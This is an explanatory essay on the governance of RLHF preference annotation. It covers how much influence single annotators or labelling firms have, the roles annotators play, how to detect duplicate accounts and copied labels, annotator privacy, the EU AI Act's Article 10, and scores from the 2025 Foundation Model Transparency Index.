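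Hiring more annotators under the same conditions would not remove this shift, and the shift would be hard to measure if people at the same firm react alike. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate an effective sample size of about 48 for 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, if each makes one judgment and the correlation within groups is 0.1. Nobody has measured the true correlation among annotators who compare model responses.

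The proposed test examines models' answers rather than annotators. It would use 200 prompts, divided equally among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral questions and borderline safety cases. Three successive versions of the open model Tülu 3 8B would each answer every prompt five times, producing 3,000 answers. Software would measure features such as how early an answer validates the user's feelings, how often it uses clinical language, and how much it validates relative to how often it suggests coping strategies. An overall score would combine the features that prove reliable.

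Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have published only the plan and its criteria for success, so there are no findings yet. A positive result would show that the measurements can detect differences in emotional style, not that stressed annotators caused them. This limit is especially clear for Tülu 3, because GPT-4o, not people, rated the new comparisons used to train it. Most public evidence about psychological strain also comes from content moderation, not preference comparisons.

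The framework's suggestions for analysing annotation logs are more useful for a regular audit. A developer could check whether an annotator's choices change during long sessions or after many distressing prompts. It could also look for annotators whose choices all change at once when the guidelines, the model or a supplier's policies change. The hypothesis becomes more plausible if the change remains after accounting for those events and for the topics judged. A test on held-out annotators from the same workforce would probably miss the change, as it would other shared biases.

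Repeated comparisons could also help explain a change between rounds. Suppose the share of judgments favouring short answers falls from 60% to 50%. The developer could ask people who took part in both rounds to judge some of the old comparisons again. If they now choose the short answer less often, their own judgments have changed. If they choose it as often as before, new annotators or new prompts are a likelier explanation.

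### What the annotators are for

A warning level such as 20% is hard to justify without knowing what role the annotators are meant to play. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes the roles of extension, evidence and authority.

In extension, annotators apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to consider, and the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. Concentration among annotators does little harm here because the preferences are supposed to come from the designers. How accurately the annotators reproduce those preferences matters more than how many annotators there are.

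When developers use feedback as evidence to find something out, whether concentration is acceptable depends on the question. It is acceptable for factual questions, such as whether a drug dose is correct, because developers should choose annotators for their knowledge, and a small group may be best. Questions about community standards, such as what a community finds offensive, usually require a representative sample because a few people's opinions are a poor substitute.

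When annotators serve as an authority, they have a right to help decide how the model behaves, whether or not they know more than the designers. The paper compares them to a "mini-legislature". Their authority depends on their being chosen randomly or representatively from the population and on the developer agreeing to respect their decisions. If one member supplies 40% of the judgments, the group no longer represents the public in any meaningful way, even if that person judges sensibly. In a panel of 1,000 people, an equal share would be 0.1%, so someone who supplies even 1% of the judgments has ten times the intended say.

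| Role | Example | Is concentration acceptable? | What an auditor could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | Should the model sound excited or neutral? | Usually | Agreement with the designers |
| Evidence about facts | Is this drug dose correct? | Yes, if the experts are accurate | Accuracy, and a second expert's view |
| Evidence about community standards | Is it offensive to repeat a song's offensive words? | Rarely | Comparison with a representative sample |
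| Authority | Should the model say who won the 2020 US election, or decline? | No | Random selection and equal shares |

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* warns against judging representatives by how often they agree with one another or with the designers' preferred answers. A test question with a "correct" answer can show whether a representative is paying attention, but a developer that dismissed people over their answers to political test questions would be choosing representatives who share its views. The examples come from the paper, but the audit checks partly extend its argument.

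### The case for a few experts

The strongest reason to rely on experts is accuracy. If three doctors each err independently 5% of the time, their majority verdict is wrong about 0.7% of the time. A majority vote of nine untrained people who each err independently 20% of the time is wrong about 2% of the time and requires three times as many labels. A small team can also discuss unclear guidelines and explain its decisions later.

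*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* adds two arguments for keeping decisions with the designers. A company has a legitimate interest in the style of its product. It also remains clearly responsible for any harm if it makes the decisions itself, whereas deferring to outside annotators lets it partly blame them.

One reply is that experts' errors may not be independent. Doctors who learned the same outdated rule will agree on the same wrong dose, so a second opinion from the same hospital may not help. Another reply is that expertise can be narrow. The paper draws on standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a particular social position can know things outsiders miss, to argue that those at risk of a harm may recognise it best. If so, a diverse group is useful even when the question has a factual answer.

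The reply about legitimacy would stand even with greater accuracy, because knowing more about elections does not give someone the right to decide how a widely used model should discuss them. The paper warns that leaving such decisions to a few designers risks elitism and paternalism. It also describes "responsibility laundering", in which a company claims to follow independent annotators but keeps control by screening or overruling them.

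These objections barely weaken the case for having doctors judge doses, but they are much stronger against having a small panel settle a political dispute. Most real tasks combine several kinds of question. For example, a single judgment of "helpfulness" might reflect both whether an answer is correct and whether it is too long. The paper therefore recommends collecting judgments on separate qualities in separate ways, which would also let a developer set a different warning level for each. Someone must still decide how much each quality counts, and that person could have more influence than any annotator.

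### Many accounts and copied labels

A contributor can avoid a warning by using several accounts. If the person who supplied 40% of the last quarter's labels had split the work equally among 20 accounts, each would have had a 2% share, and the effective number of people would have appeared to be 125 instead of 6.

Comparisons between two similarly good responses are a poor test of how careful an annotator is, but they can help detect shared or copied work. If two people choose independently and are equally likely to pick either response, they will agree on 20 comparisons in a row only about once in a million times. Two hundred annotators form 19,900 pairs, so even one such match would be suspicious.

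But people with similar tastes agree much more often. If every pair of people independently agreed on 80% of comparisons, about 230 pairs would match on all 20 by chance. An auditor would need other evidence, such as shared payment details or accounts that always work at the same times.

The same check could flag contractors who copy their verdicts from one chatbot. Hidden test questions and repeated comparisons might miss them, since a good chatbot can answer clear questions correctly and give consistent verdicts. Comparing contractors' choices with those of several popular chatbots would also help. But a contractor may honestly agree with a chatbot, so this evidence should not be enough to dismiss anyone.

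### Annotators' privacy

These checks require information that annotators may not want to share. Thousands of judgments about politics, religion or health can reveal a person's views even without a name. Under European data protection law, pseudonymous records still count as personal data if additional information can link them to a person. Giving each annotator one code across several companies would reveal who dominates more than one dataset, but it would also make annotators easier to identify.

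The labelling firm could keep the list that links annotators' codes to their names, while an independent auditor sees only the codes. The developer could then publish shares by firm and the effective number of people without releasing individual records. It could also add noise to the published figures, as in differential privacy. Small groups need more care, because a table for a language with three annotators may identify them all.

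Annotators also need protection from the audit, because developers could use a list of people with unusual influence to dismiss dissenters. Developers should decide in advance what influence scores can be used for, and let annotators explain their choices before taking work away from them.

### What the law and public disclosures cover

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act requires data governance for high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Its rules cover the data's origin, preparation steps such as annotation and labelling, and possible biases. The data must also be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors.

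Article 10 does not limit one annotator's share of the labels or require developers to calculate that share. Its requirement for representative data mainly concerns the people on whom the system will be used, not the annotators. Article 10 also does not apply to every chatbot, because the Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. A developer could therefore document its labelling process thoroughly without revealing that one firm supplied 80% of the labels.

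Public disclosure is also limited. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose. Three of these cover new data that people produce for training: its five largest sources, the instructions people received, and workers' pay, location and labour protections.

The list of sources could show that a company relies on a particular supplier, but the indicator does not cover the share each source provided. None of the three indicators covers how many labels each person supplied or how much influence those labels had, so a company could score full marks on all three without publishing any measure of concentration.

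These indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data. The average score for the group was 31%. IBM scored 100%, Google and Meta 33%, Anthropic 25%, and OpenAI 8% (one of the 12 indicators). Midjourney, Mistral and xAI scored zero.

Across all 100 indicators, the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may reflect the new and stricter indicators, but companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's summary page, reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before.

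Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing information about their training data, and naming a supplier or publishing detailed guidelines could help a competitor. But they conclude that such pressures explain only part of the difference in disclosure between companies. IBM met all 34 indicators on the resources used to build its model, including data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral met none.

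Reporting concentration need not reveal much commercially sensitive information. A developer could report that its largest supplier provided 60% of new comparisons, up from 45% in the previous round, without naming the supplier or publishing any prompts. An outside auditor with confidential access to the log could check the figures.
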